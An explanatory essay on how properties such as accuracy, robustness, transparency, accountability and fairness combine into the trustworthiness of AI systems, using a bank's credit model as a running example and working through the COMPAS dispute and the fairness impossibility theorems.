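# How fairness, transparency, safety and other properties combine into the trustworthiness of an AI system

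## What trustworthiness, trust and acceptance mean

Trustworthy AI is the usual name in policy and research for AI systems that people have good reason to rely on. Governments, standards bodies and computer scientists explain the term by listing properties such a system should have, including safety, privacy, transparency, robustness and fairness. This practice predates modern AI. Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, traced it to research on "trustworthy computing", which built on a 1999 report by the US National Academies. Microsoft took up the theme in 2002 with an internal paper that named security, privacy, reliability and business integrity. Two decades of research on ordinary software produced a list of reliability, safety, security, privacy, availability and usability. The list then grew with machine learning to include accuracy on new data, robustness, fairness, accountability, transparency,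 explainability and ethical use, and Wing left it open to further additions.

An example helps to keep these words apart. A bank uses a model to help decide who gets a credit card. From what the bank knows about an applicant, such as income, debts and past payments, the model estimates the chance that the applicant will fail to repay. An employee, or a rule that the bank has set, turns the estimate into a yes or a no. The US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, or OCC (2026), which supervises banks, has a framework for examining how they use AI (it writes "Super Intelligence", a term that some US agencies now use for AI). The framework lists credit decisions first among these uses, and its components include human control, privacy, testing, auditability and transparency.

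### What each property asks of the credit model

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has defined most of the properties, taking many of the definitions from international standards. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) defines accuracy as the closeness of results to the true values. If the model gives a group of applicants a 5 per cent chance of default, about 5 in 100 of them should default, and this should hold for next year's applicants as well as for the past customers whose records trained the model. Reliability means that the model keeps performing as required, without failure, for a stated time under stated conditions.

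NIST defines robustness as the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, so the model's estimates should stay accurate in a recession or when many applicants have short credit histories. Wing uses the term for how sensitive the output is to changes in the input, so a model isn't robust if a few dollars more or less of income change the decision. A model can be robust in Wing's sense but not in NIST's, because it can respond smoothly to small changes in input and still be wrong when a recession changes how everybody repays.

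Under defined conditions, a safe system does not endanger life, health, property or the environment. A card model is unlikely to endanger life, but it can put a customer's property at risk by setting a credit limit far above what the customer can repay. Security covers attacks such as theft of applicants' data, false records slipped into the training data, and applicants learning which answers to alter. Resilience is the narrower ability to recover from a shock or to degrade gracefully, for instance by passing cases to a human when a data feed fails. Privacy limits what the bank may observe and gives applicants some control over information about themselves. It covers inference as well as collection, because a bank that never asks about illness may still be able to guess it from purchases.

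NIST uses transparency for what happened in a system, explainability for how the system reached a decision, and interpretability for why, meaning what the decision signifies to the person who receives it. An applicant refused by a bank would learn from transparency that a model scored the application and on which data, from explainability how the model turns such data into a score, and from interpretability why this score led to a refusal. Accountability means that somebody at the bank has to answer for the refusal. The OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy states, calls in its *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) for people adversely affected by an AI system to get information that enables them to challenge its output.

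Fairness is the hardest to define. NIST ties it to equality, equity and the control of harmful bias, and adds that a system with less bias is not necessarily fair. The bank might approve men and women at the same rate but use an application form that a blind person cannot fill in. Fairness also has several formal definitions, such as equal outcomes across groups and similar treatment of similar individuals. Robustness and privacy have formal definitions too, but Wing doubted that every property can be formally defined, and gave transparency and ethics as examples of those that may not be.

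### Three official lists

NIST lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. The EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, an independent body that advised the European Commission, set out seven requirements in its *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* of April 2019. The OECD has five principles. The three lists largely overlap.

| Property | NIST | EU expert group | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, reliability | Own entry | Under technical robustness and safety | Under robustness, security and safety |
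| Safety | Own entry | Same entry as above | Same entry as above |
| Security | Own entry, with resilience | Same entry as above | Same entry as above |
| Transparency, explanation | Two entries, one shared with accountability | Own entry | Own entry |
| Accountability | Shared with transparency | Own entry | Own entry |
| Privacy | Own entry | Own entry, with data governance | Under human rights and democratic values |
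| Fairness | Own entry | Own entry, with diversity and non-discrimination | Under human rights and democratic values |
| Human oversight | No entry; a means to safety | Own entry | Under human rights and democratic values |
| Society and environment | No entry | Own entry | Own entry, with inclusive growth |

The substantive differences are in the last two rows. The EU group and the OECD count human control and the good of society among the things that make AI trustworthy, whereas NIST mentions human intervention mainly as a way of keeping systems safe. Most of the other differences are in how the lists group the same properties. For example, explanation takes up most of two entries in one list and a single entry in the others, which matters only if someone counts the entries or gives each of them equal weight. There is also more agreement on the names of the properties than on their content.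 RAi UK's *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from a British research network, reports an emerging consensus on the properties but no universally accepted definition of trustworthiness.

No finished revision of any of the three lists appeared in 2025 or 2026. NIST's list is part of its voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* of January 2023. On 9 December 2026 NIST (2026) released a draft successor, the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, for public comment, but the seven entries of 2023 stand until NIST adopts a final text. The OECD last revised its principles in May 2024, when it added passages on misinformation, misuse and the means to override or shut down a harmful system. By then 47 jurisdictions had endorsed the principles, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. In 2026 the OECD added a separate guide for companies on managing AI risks,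 which is described in *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (AusNCP, 2026), by Australia's contact point for the OECD's business rules. The EU group's list is still the 2019 version.

### Merit, attitude and conduct

Even if the bank's model had every property in the table, people might not trust it, because trust is their attitude towards it. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (Duenser and Douglas, 2023) compares several definitions of trust, which share the idea that a person relies on another party without being certain how that party will act, and stands to lose if things go wrong. Trustworthiness, by contrast, belongs to the party being relied on. A system is trustworthy when it and the people who run it together merit a given person's reliance for a given task.

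In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, a March 2026 review of 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues observe that some scholars use "trustworthiness" to mean an objective attribute of the system, while others use it to mean what people perceive in it. If trustworthiness were a perception, a fraudulent system that everyone believed in would be trustworthy by definition, and we could not call that trust misplaced. The objective sense avoids this problem but raises the question of who decides what counts as merit. Mehrotra and colleagues conclude that people with the power to define the concept shape it. That is a reason to be suspicious of any particular list of what makes a system trustworthy, but hardly a reason to give up the distinction between deserving trust and having it.

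Acceptance means that the people a system affects agree to its use, or at least do not oppose it. Acceptability is normative and means that people would have no good reason to reject the use, whether or not they actually accept it. "Affected" has a broad meaning here. The OECD counts as stakeholders everyone involved in or affected by an AI system, directly or indirectly. This includes the card applicant, who never uses the model and had no say in the bank's choice of it.

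In practice, these four things do not always occur together. Suppose the bank trained its model in years of easy credit, and the model underestimates defaults once a recession begins. Employees who have seen it do well keep trusting and following it, though it no longer merits their trust. Duenser and Douglas call this overtrust, meaning that the user believes a technology can do more than it can, and may misuse it as a result. Overtrust is a known problem with chatbots too. Mehrotra and colleagues cite a 2023 test of ChatGPT on simulated legal cases, in which laypeople often trusted the system too much.

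In the reverse case, the model is accurate, fair and well explained, but applicants still go to a bank where a person decides, because they think no computer can judge character. They refuse to rely on a system that deserves it. An outside observer may find it hard to tell this case from a third, in which the applicants have noticed something the bank never measured.

Acceptance without trust is also common, so high acceptance is weak evidence of trust. If every bank uses much the same model, a person who needs a card will apply and say nothing, even if she thinks the model is unfair. She accepts the system in the thin sense above, but only because she has nowhere else to go. Duenser and Douglas give the example of workers whose jobs require them to use technology from a company they distrust. They also point out that people may not know they are dealing with an AI system, in which case they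 cannot oppose it.

It is even weaker evidence of acceptability. Imagine that the model turns down nearly everyone from one small immigrant community, including many who would have repaid. Almost all the bank's other applicants are content, so the model's use is widely accepted, but the people it harms have a good reason to reject it.

### Who relies, on what, for which task

The definition of trustworthiness above mentions a given person and a given task, and both are essential. On what philosophers call the three-place view, trustworthiness is a relation between someone, the thing they rely on, and what they rely on it to do, so "this model is trustworthy" is incomplete until it specifies who is relying on the model and for what.

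Whether to trust a system depends most obviously on the task. Duenser and Douglas note that we may trust a medical system to give medical advice without trusting it to give legal advice. The task can also reverse what counts as a good result. In Wing's example, a vision system that identifies cars on the road should ignore a dent in a door, but one that checks cars at the end of a production line must detect it. Likewise, it might be reasonable to rely on the credit model to set a card's limit but not to choose tenants. Engineers deal with this by defining in advance the conditions under which a system is supposed to work. RAi UK points out that this is much harder for general-purpose models, since people use them for tasks that nobody specified.

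Whether a model merits reliance also depends on who is relying on it and for what. The bank relies on the model to predict losses, while the applicant has to rely on it for a fair assessment. A model that predicts losses very well by using a proxy for ethnic origin would merit the bank's reliance but not the applicant's. Duenser and Douglas suggest thinking of trust as a kind of contract whose terms differ from person to person, so one applicant's contract may include privacy and another's may not.

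People need different things from a system, but whether it meets a given person's need is a question of fact, and people can be wrong about it. Trustworthiness is therefore not a matter of taste. The three-place view does make it harder to defend a single list of characteristics for all systems. NIST acknowledges that all the characteristics on its own list rarely apply in every setting, and that their importance varies with the situation.

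### Whether software can be trustworthy at all

Philosophers disagree most about the middle place in the relation, the thing relied on. According to one argument, trusting is more than expecting something to happen, because a person who trusts can be betrayed and not merely disappointed. Only a being with motives or obligations can betray, and a credit model has neither. On this view, the bank can rely on its model, as it relies on its cash machines, but nobody can trust the model, so "trustworthy" is the wrong word for it. Romaric Jannel and Jonathan Tallant (2026) use the term "trustability" for whether a thing is of a kind that trust can apply to, which one has to settle before asking whether it merits trust.

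Giacomo Zanotti and colleagues (2024) reject the conclusion. They see no reason why "trustworthy" must mean the same thing for AI as for people. An AI system could count as trustworthy if it is reliable and also has morally valuable features, such as fairness, transparency and respect for human autonomy. Others argue that "trust" describes users' attitude to AI systems better than "reliance" does, because users attribute intentions to these systems more readily than to other machines. Duenser and Douglas warn that treating a system as having intentions is a step towards treating it as morally responsible, which excuses its developers. They instead distinguish reliance on the technology from trust in the people who supply it.

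The disagreement is over whether trust requires the possibility of betrayal. People who think it does cannot apply the word to software, while those who accept the looser definition common in research on automation, an attitude that something will help one reach one's goals under uncertainty, can. To that extent, the disagreement is about wording. But the narrower view also has some substance, which the official lists support. All of them include accountability, and a credit model cannot be accountable, so the OECD assigns that duty to "AI actors", the organisations and individuals who build, deploy or operate a system. Even opacity, which looks like a technical fact about a model, is partly a decision, because someone at the bank judged an inscrutable model good enough to use.

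Applicants also seem to see it this way, if only because they know the bank and do not know the model. Duenser and Douglas describe how trust in a familiar company, or distrust of it, carries over to whatever technology it adopts. A definition of trustworthiness should include the people behind the system, because they are much of what applicants base their judgement on. It should also include the software, because a well-meaning bank can have a bad model.

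### Three open questions

Even with the terms defined, it remains unclear how the properties affect one another. If the bank removes personal data from its records to protect privacy, its estimates may become less accurate or its refusals harder to explain. It is also unclear whether a regulator comparing two banks' models could combine the seven judgements on each into one score or one ranking.

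Much of the literature assumes that people would accept a model with all of the properties, even when it turns them down. Duenser and Douglas reviewed 172 papers that discuss trust in AI in some detail. Of these, 108 discussed trust in connection with transparency and explainability, 20 with fairness, and 8 with contestability, the possibility of challenging a decision. Many of the 108 assumed that explanations build trust. Few tested this, and the results of those that did were unclear about when explanations help and whom they help.

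## How some properties depend on others

The properties on the official lists support one another in four ways that are easy to confuse. One property can be a precondition of another, which is worth little without it. It can provide evidence about another, or ensure a remedy when another fails. Two properties can also overlap, meaning that they are partly the same thing.

### Validity as a precondition

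NIST puts "valid and reliable" at the base of its diagram of seven characteristics because it considers this a necessary condition of trustworthiness. A system is valid when objective evidence confirms that it meets the requirements of its intended use. "Accountable and transparent" is in a vertical box beside the others because it relates to all of them.

The credit model shows why trustworthiness needs such a base. If its estimates have nothing to do with who repays, the bank cannot rely on it for lending, and treating men and women alike only spreads the errors evenly. But a system can have some of the other properties without being valid, so it would be wrong to read the diagram as saying that all of them require validity. A model that never produces an estimate and passes every application to an employee endangers nobody and leaks nothing. It is therefore safe and private by NIST's own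 definitions, though that is no reason to rely on it. NIST seems to accept that a system can have such properties without being valid, since its examples of undesirable systems include inaccurate ones that are secure, privacy-enhanced and transparent.

Safety often depends on accuracy once people act on a system's output. If a model overestimates what customers can repay, a bank that relies on it will set credit limits high enough to ruin some of them.

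Whether fairness requires accurate predictions depends on what fairness means. Suppose a bank has 500 credit cards to give out and 1,000 applicants, 800 of whom would repay, and it draws names at random. Every applicant has a one in two chance, so on average the approval rate is the same for every group. The error rates are also the same on average, because in each group the bank turns away half of those who would repay and accepts half of those who would not. On average 400 cards go to people who repay and 100 to people who default, whereas a perfect model would give all 500 to people who repay. The lottery is inaccurate, but it is fair if fairness means equal chances. However, someone who has always paid on time does no better in it than someone who never has, and many people would call that unfair. To be fair in the sense of responding to relevant differences between applicants, the bank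 would need to predict accurately who will repay.

A lottery can also be a system that works. If 100 families with equal claims apply for 30 school places, there is nothing to predict, and a properly random draw does what it should. Validity therefore has to mean doing the task well, whatever the task is. Under that definition, NIST's treatment of validity as the base for the other properties is still correct.

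### Transparency as evidence

Suppose the bank publishes its model, and anyone can see that it deducts points from applicants in the districts where most members of an ethnic minority live. The system is completely transparent, but it still discriminates. NIST likewise warns that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate, private, secure or fair. It adds that it is difficult to determine whether an opaque system has these properties, and to keep checking as the system changes. Transparency therefore helps outsiders check whether a system is fair, and the check may show that it is not.

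Evidence can also be poor. Turilli and Floridi (2009), in *The ethics of information transparency*, require disclosed information to be meaningful, true, comprehensible, accessible and useful. They also want organisations to disclose how they produced the information, because readers cannot judge financial statements, for example, without knowing how the organisation collected and interpreted the figures. If the bank reports equal approval rates for men and women, readers need to know whether it counted people its staff discouraged from applying.

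Even true information can mislead, as *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) points out, and too much of it can tell people less than a well-chosen part would. Duenser and Douglas note that an explanation is a representation of how a system works, so its reader has to trust the developer to have made it accurate. The papers they reviewed rarely discussed whether explanations were accurate. A letter explaining a credit refusal is therefore weaker evidence about the credit model than access to the model itself.

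### Accountability as a remedy

Accountability matters most when some other property has failed. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (Loi and Spielkamp, 2021) divides it into three parts: somebody is responsible for the decision, that party is able and willing to give its reasons to somebody entitled to demand them, and it can face a sanction, which may be as mild as blame or lost business. Nobody can give reasons without revealing something, which explains why NIST holds that accountability presupposes transparency. A system can still be transparent without anyone being accountable for it.

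A disclosure can be good evidence and still be useless to the person who receives it. If a bank sends a refused applicant her score, the pass mark and all 2,000 numbers in the model's formula, but has no appeals office and no regulator hears complaints, she has no remedy. Critics of transparency have this sort of case in mind when they object that transparency does not equate to responsibility, a criticism that *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) lists among several. But a researcher who gathered a thousand such letters might find a pattern of discrimination in them.

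Accountability requires more than a named person who answers questions. Loi and Spielkamp describe a personnel officer who rates job applicants with software. Her managers press her to use it for every post and have not trained her to recognise when it is unsuitable. When someone challenges a decision, she gives her reasons honestly, but they are inadequate because she does not know that the software was unsuitable for that post. Punishing her would achieve little, since her managers made the choices that mattered.

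An organisation can be accountable without disclosing information to the public. According to Loi and Spielkamp, accountability requires at least one outside party with the right to ask specific questions and receive truthful answers. That party can be an auditor, and another body, such as a court, can hold the power to punish. A bank could therefore be accountable for a model that its customers never see, which is useful where publication would damage another property, such as privacy.

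The value of a remedy depends on the harm. A bank can reopen a credit card application and issue the card, but nobody can undo a death caused by a wrong diagnosis. Accountability therefore supports fairness in lending partly by correcting individual decisions, while it supports safety in medicine mostly by making people careful beforehand. NIST accordingly advises developers to adjust their transparency and accountability practices in advance where life or liberty is at stake.

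### Counting one thing twice

Wing describes the properties on both her lists, for ordinary software and for AI, as overlapping. NIST includes resilience in security and relates it to robustness, which it treats as part of validity. A model that breaks down when conditions change can therefore be rated lower on both security and validity for the same fault. Accountability and transparency also overlap. Loi and Spielkamp analysed 16 guidelines on AI in the public sector and found that the sections on these two properties commonly contain the same or similar instructions, which they explain by saying that one property depends on the other.

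Overlap between properties distorts any count of how many a system satisfies. If a single feature decides *k* of a checklist's *n* equally weighted entries, that feature has a weight of *k/n* rather than 1/*n*. Suppose a regulator uses NIST's seven entries and judges both "accountable and transparent" and "explainable and interpretable" by whether a bank sends letters giving reasons for a refusal. Bank A sends such letters but discriminates, so it passes six entries out of seven. Bank B treats everyone fairly but sends no letters, so it passes five. If the regulator merges the two entries about explanation, the banks tie at five out of six, although neither has changed anything.

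However, two properties can fail together without overlapping. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019), a British guide to AI in the public sector, points out that outdated training data can make a model less accurate and also introduce bias. The bank then loses money on bad loans, and recent immigrants who would have repaid cannot get a card. A regulator should count both losses, even though they have the same cause. A rough test of whether the losses are separate is whether anyone would still have a complaint if the bank fixed only one. The immigrants might, because a model can become more accurate on average while still misjudging them.

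The test is harder to apply to transparency and fairness. If transparency matters only because it helps make systems fair and safe, then crediting it separately counts the same benefit twice. But if people are owed transparency regardless of its results, it deserves a separate entry.

### Whether transparency is valuable in itself

Most writing on AI ethics treats transparency as a means to other goals. *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a survey of 84 ethics guidelines, found transparency in 73 of them, more than any other property. The guidelines presented it mainly as a way to reduce harm and improve AI, and only a few linked it to democracy. *Signs for Ethical AI* (2020) reports that most of the literature it reviewed treats transparency as necessary for achieving the other properties.

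The best argument for this view comes from Turilli and Floridi, who call transparency a "pro-ethical condition" rather than an ethical principle in itself. They argue that its moral significance depends on what someone discloses and what the disclosure does. When a computer tells its user about new e-mail, nothing of moral interest follows. When Ford recalled 13 million Firestone tyres that were prone to blow out, people's safety depended on the information reaching them. Enron released partial and false information about its finances, which undermined accountability and welfare. The Enron example is the weakest, because false information fails Turilli and Floridi's own test of what transparency should provide. *Challenges for Transparency* (Weller, 2017) gives a better reason not to treat transparency as a universal good, which is that people with bad aims can exploit real openness to manipulate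 others.

Someone who thinks transparency is valuable in itself can reply that something can have value even when other considerations outweigh it. The e-mail example is harder to answer because the disclosure in it seems to have no moral value. The natural answer is to claim only that disclosure by those who hold power over others is valuable in itself.

Loi and Spielkamp make a claim of this limited kind. They first list three reasons to value public transparency as a means to other ends: exposure deters misconduct, outside experts and citizens find faults, and people can make an informed choice about using a system. The strength of each reason depends on what transparency achieves in practice. The media may cover only a few cases, a small group of experts is often enough to find the faults, and an informed choice doesn't help someone dealing with a public office that offers no alternative.

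Their remaining reason is democratic self-government. They imagine a company that supplies a government with software for important decisions. The company's chief executive has built in principles that are ethically and economically sounder than the ones the government asked for. The public is better off, but officials do not understand how the software works. The people no longer govern themselves, because a company they cannot hold to account is deciding for them. On this view, citizens are entitled to an explanation of how public bodies decide, even if they do not ask for one and it improves nothing.

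Loi and Spielkamp acknowledge the objection that the public may be neither interested in such information nor able to use it. Lack of interest seems a weak objection, since people who stay at home on election day do not lose the right to vote. Lack of ability is a more serious one, because information that neither citizens nor their representatives can understand does not help them govern themselves. Even this view, then, does not justify the letter with 2,000 numbers.

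The example of the well-meaning company is persuasive, but it does not quite show that transparency is valuable in itself. Here, self-government is valued for its own sake, and transparency is valued because self-government requires it, a view Turilli and Floridi could accept. The example does show that transparency in government can be justified without proof that it improves outcomes. It applies less well to a private bank, which does not decide in its applicants' name. For the bank, it may be better to argue, as a Kantian would, that respecting people as rational agents includes being honest with them about decisions that affect their lives. An applicant would then have a claim to the reasons for her refusal even if she could do nothing with them, though weightier duties might override that claim.

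### What follows for a checklist

The other properties depend on validity, so a checklist that treats all seven as equal and separate is inadequate. If the credit model cannot predict repayment, the bank has no reason to use it for lending, even if it has the other six properties. NIST describes trustworthiness as "only as strong as its weakest characteristics".

Transparency affects how much a regulator should trust assessments of the other properties. For example, a regulator that can test a bank's model can judge its fairness from the results, rather than relying on the bank's word. An assurance argument, which is a structured case for a claim about a system, can make the role of transparency explicit by using what an organisation discloses as evidence. Accountability matters most where assessments of the other properties are likely to be wrong and the damage can still be repaired.

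Several frameworks separate the properties into groups. *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* has four headings, which it calls "deeply interrelated" but not equal. Accountability and transparency govern the whole process of building and using a system, while fairness and sustainability are the qualities people have to answer for. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *AI and Ethics*, divide Australia's eight official principles in a similar way. They treat five, including fairness, privacy and safety, much like the qualities that engineers already design into software. They treat the other three, transparency, contestability and accountability, as matters of governance.

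Both schemes agree with NIST that transparency and accountability differ in kind from the other properties, but unlike NIST, neither treats validity and reliability as the base. The British guide puts accuracy and reliability under safety, which is itself part of sustainability, and Zhu and colleagues list reliability with safety as one of the five qualities. NIST's arrangement is better on this point, because nobody has a reason to rely on a system for a task it fails at, however well it does otherwise. But being the base does not make validity the most important property. A model that predicts repayment perfectly but leaks every applicant's records is no more fit for use than one that guesses. A checklist can still help a bank check that it has not forgotten privacy, provided that nobody treats the number of items ticked as a measure of trustworthiness.

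## Why a single property such as fairness can conflict with itself

People can mean several things by fairness, and often no system can satisfy them all, even if a checklist treats fairness as a single requirement. Researchers on educational and employment tests encountered this problem in the 1960s and 1970s, as Smola and Smola (2026) recount in *The Pokémon Theorem*. It became widely known in 2016 through a dispute over a risk score used in American courts.

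### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of committing another crime, using a questionnaire with no questions about race. Many US courts consult it on bail, sentencing and parole. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and checked who was arrested again within two years. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* counts any score above 4 as higher risk. Among defendants with no new arrest, 45 per cent of black defendants and 23 per cent of white defendants had a higher-risk score. Among those with a new arrest, 28 per cent of black defendants and 48 per cent of white defendants had a low score.

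ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, the company behind the tool, "unequivocally" rejected the charge in *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that a higher-risk score meant much the same whatever a defendant's race. On ProPublica's own counts, 63 per cent of black defendants and 59 per cent of white defendants with such a score were arrested again. ProPublica agreed that the figure was about 60 per cent for both groups, but stood by its finding about the tool's errors.

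So the two sides hardly disagreed about the numbers. ProPublica measured how many of the people who did not reoffend had a higher-risk score, while Northpointe measured how many of the people with a higher-risk score reoffended.

### The measures and how they are related

The same measures apply to the credit model. Let S be an applicant's score, and let Y be 1 if the applicant would default and 0 if not. The bank refuses everyone whose score is above a cutoff. Following the definitions that Chouldechova (2017) gives in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, one can then compare two groups of applicants in four ways:

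- Calibration: among applicants with the same score, the same share would default in each group. In symbols, P(Y = 1 | S = s) is the same in both groups for every score s. A stricter version also requires this share to equal s.
- Positive predictive value (PPV): the share of refused applicants who would have defaulted, P(Y = 1 | refused).
- False positive rate (FPR): the share of reliable applicants whom the bank refuses, P(refused | Y = 0).
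- False negative rate (FNR): the share of defaulters whom the bank accepts, P(accepted | Y = 1).

Northpointe relied on PPV and ProPublica on the two error rates. Calibration differs slightly from equal PPV, because a calibrated score can still produce unequal PPVs if the refused members of one group mostly score just above the cutoff and those of the other score far above it.

Chouldechova showed that the last three measures are tied together by the base rate p, which is the share of a group that has the predicted outcome. In a group of N applicants, pN would default. The bank refuses a share 1 − FNR of them, so it correctly refuses pN(1 − FNR) people. For each correct refusal there are (1 − PPV)/PPV mistaken ones, by the definition of PPV. Multiplying the two gives the number of reliable applicants whom the bank refuses, and dividing by all (1 − p)N reliable applicants gives the false positive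 rate:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This follows from counting alone, so it holds for any yes-or-no prediction, whether a person or a machine makes it. If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must also differ unless there are no false positives.

Suppose that half of group A and a fifth of group B would default, and that in both groups the model has a PPV of 80 per cent and catches 80 per cent of defaulters.

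| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Defaulters refused | 400 | 160 |
| Reliable applicants refused | 100 | 40 |
| PPV | 400 of 500 = 80% | 160 of 200 = 80% |
| False positive rate | 100 of 500 = 20% | 40 of 800 = 5% |

A refusal is equally well founded in both groups, yet a reliable applicant from group A is four times as likely to get one.

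The bank can remove this difference only by creating another. If it keeps the PPV at 80 per cent and cuts group A's false positive rate to 5 per cent, it can refuse only 25 reliable applicants and 100 defaulters in that group, so it accepts the other 400 defaulters. Chouldechova did a similar calculation for COMPAS and found that the false negative rate for black defendants would have to rise to about 70 per cent. Alternatively, the bank can raise group B's false positive rate to 20 per cent. It then refuses 160 reliable applicants in group B instead of 40, the PPV there falls to 50 per cent, and nobody in group A is better off. An illustration in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes this second approach, equalising false positive rates at about 27 per cent by lowering the cutoff for the group with the lower base rate. Chouldechova nevertheless thought that letting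 the PPVs differ, for instance through separate cutoffs, might be the best option in some cases.

Most of the gap in false positive rates that ProPublica found in COMPAS comes from the difference in base rates. In Broward County, 51 per cent of black defendants and 39 per cent of white defendants were arrested again. If COMPAS had had the same PPV and false negative rate for black defendants as for white ones, its false positive rate would, by the identity, have been 38 per cent for black defendants, against 23 per cent for white ones. The rest of the gap arose mainly because scores above 4 picked out 72 per cent of the black defendants who were arrested again, but only 52 per cent of the white defendants who were.

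The base rates are open to doubt because they count arrests, not crimes. According to FBI figures that Chouldechova cites, police cleared 46 per cent of violent crimes and 19.4 per cent of property crimes. If police catch a larger share of offenders from one group, the data exaggerate the difference between the groups, and the error affects all of these measures.

### The theorem for scores

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved a similar result that does not assume a cutoff in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. The first of their three conditions is that the score is calibrated in the strict sense within each group. The second is that people who have the predicted outcome get the same average score in both groups, and the third is that people who do not have it also get the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups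 have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction.

To sketch the proof, let x be the average score of defaulters and y the average score of reliable applicants, and suppose each is the same in both groups. If the score is calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p, so p = px + (1 − p)y, or p(1 − x) = (1 − p)y. The groups have different base rates, so this must hold for two values of p, which is possible only if x = 1 and y = 0. Every defaulter then has a score of 1 and every reliable applicant a score of 0, which is perfect prediction.

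When base rates are equal, a model can meet all three conditions, but it may still fail to. The simplest way to meet them is to give everyone the same score, which would do little to help a bank choose between applicants. Replacing the model with a loan officer would not remove the conflict, because the theorem applies to any method of assigning scores, including human judgement.

Smola and Smola extend the conflict to equal selection rates, the requirement that the bank refuse the same share of each group. They prove that when base rates differ, an informative but imperfect score can satisfy at most one of equal selection rates, equal error rates and calibration. The credit-card lottery described earlier had equal selection rates and equal error rates, but its results were unrelated to who would repay. According to their theorem, only an uninformative score can have both when base rates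 differ.

### Whether fairness requires all of them

The theorems rule out fairness only if fairness requires each of the measures. *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) examines eleven proposed measures and rejects all but calibration as requirements of fairness.

He argues from an example in which everyone gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is then assigned at random to room A or room B. The predictor reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above one half. Room A has twelve coins with a 75 per cent chance and eight with 12.5 per cent, while room B has ten with 60 per cent and ten with 40 per cent. On average, ten of the twenty coins in each room land heads, so the base rates are equal. But the false positive rate is 30 per cent in room A and 40 per cent in room B, the false negative rates are 10 and 40 per cent, and the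 PPVs are 75 and 60 per cent. These rates differ because room B's coins are harder to predict, and nobody has been treated unfairly because of their room.

Critics reply that rooms are not like races. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* reports that several philosophers think a group's history affects whether a prediction about its members is fair. For example, people from a disadvantaged group may live in poor neighbourhoods. Living there predicts loan default, so those who would repay have difficulty showing it. Lazar and Stone hold that a model is unfair when its predictions are worse for a disadvantaged group and its makers could correct this without making predictions for advantaged groups unreasonably worse.

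Hedden needs only one fair system with unequal error rates to show that fairness does not require equal error rates. I see no good objection to his coin example on that point.

However, the example does not show that unequal error rates between real groups are harmless, and calibration alone is a weak safeguard. Suppose that 30 per cent of each ethnic group in a district default, and the bank gives every resident a score of 30 per cent without looking at their incomes. The score is calibrated for every ethnic group, but if most residents belong to a minority, most of the reliable borrowers harmed by the bank's failure to check incomes will also belong to it. Hedden accepts that calibration is probably not sufficient for fairness, and that unequal error rates can be evidence of a problem. Hellman (2020) similarly argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that an unequal ratio of false positives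 to false negatives is a reason to suspect unfairness but does not constitute it.

Which errors matter also depends on how they affect people. A false positive is a serious wrong if it keeps a defendant in jail, but may be welcome if it leads to an offer of job training. So no single ranking of fairness measures will suit every system, which is a reason to choose them separately for each use.

### How far the conflict binds in practice

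The theorems rule out exact equality, which few regulators would demand. If the base rates in the credit example were 30 and 20 per cent instead of 50 and 20, with everything else unchanged, the false positive rates would be 8.6 and 5 per cent. A regulator that tolerated differences of up to five percentage points would pass the model on all three measures.

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) explored this systematically in *The Possibility of Fairness*. With a tolerance of five points, they found many combinations of error rates and PPVs that satisfied all three measures when base rates differed by less than 20 points. They then searched real datasets for groups of people whom a model could select while staying within the tolerances. In Taiwanese loan data, where 21 per cent of women and 24 per cent of men had the predicted outcome, such a group existed no matter how many people were selected.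 In data from one Ukrainian school test, no such group existed, although the base rates of 4 per cent for girls and 11 per cent for boys differed by only about six points. A small difference in base rates therefore does not guarantee a fair solution, and fair solutions are more common when base rates are near 50 per cent.

The search used the actual outcomes, which a bank does not know when it decides, so it shows that a fair selection exists but not that a model can be trained to find it. Work on trained models is less encouraging. In *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025), researchers tried to satisfy several fairness measures along with equal false omission rates, meaning that the same share of accepted applicants would default in each group. Often no solution existed at a tolerance of five points, so they raised it to ten and dropped two of the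 other measures, equal selection rates and equal false positive rates. In *Responsible AI for Predicting Delayed Hospital Discharge Among Older Adults*, models ranked patients about equally well within each group, but their calibration often differed between groups by more than 20 per cent. A standard correction improved calibration overall but made these differences larger.

Smola and Smola show that the gap in selection rates plus the gap in error rates (the larger of the gaps in true and false positive rates) must be at least the difference in base rates multiplied by TPR − FPR. Here TPR is the share of defaulters the bank catches, and FPR is the share of reliable applicants it refuses. If a model catches 80 per cent of defaulters and refuses 20 per cent of reliable applicants, the gaps must total at least 18 percentage points when base rates differ by 30 points, but only 6 when they differ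 by 10. In tests on COMPAS and income data, most methods for removing group information from a model's inputs produced totals considerably above this minimum. Some of the unfairness in existing systems is therefore avoidable, even where the theorems apply.

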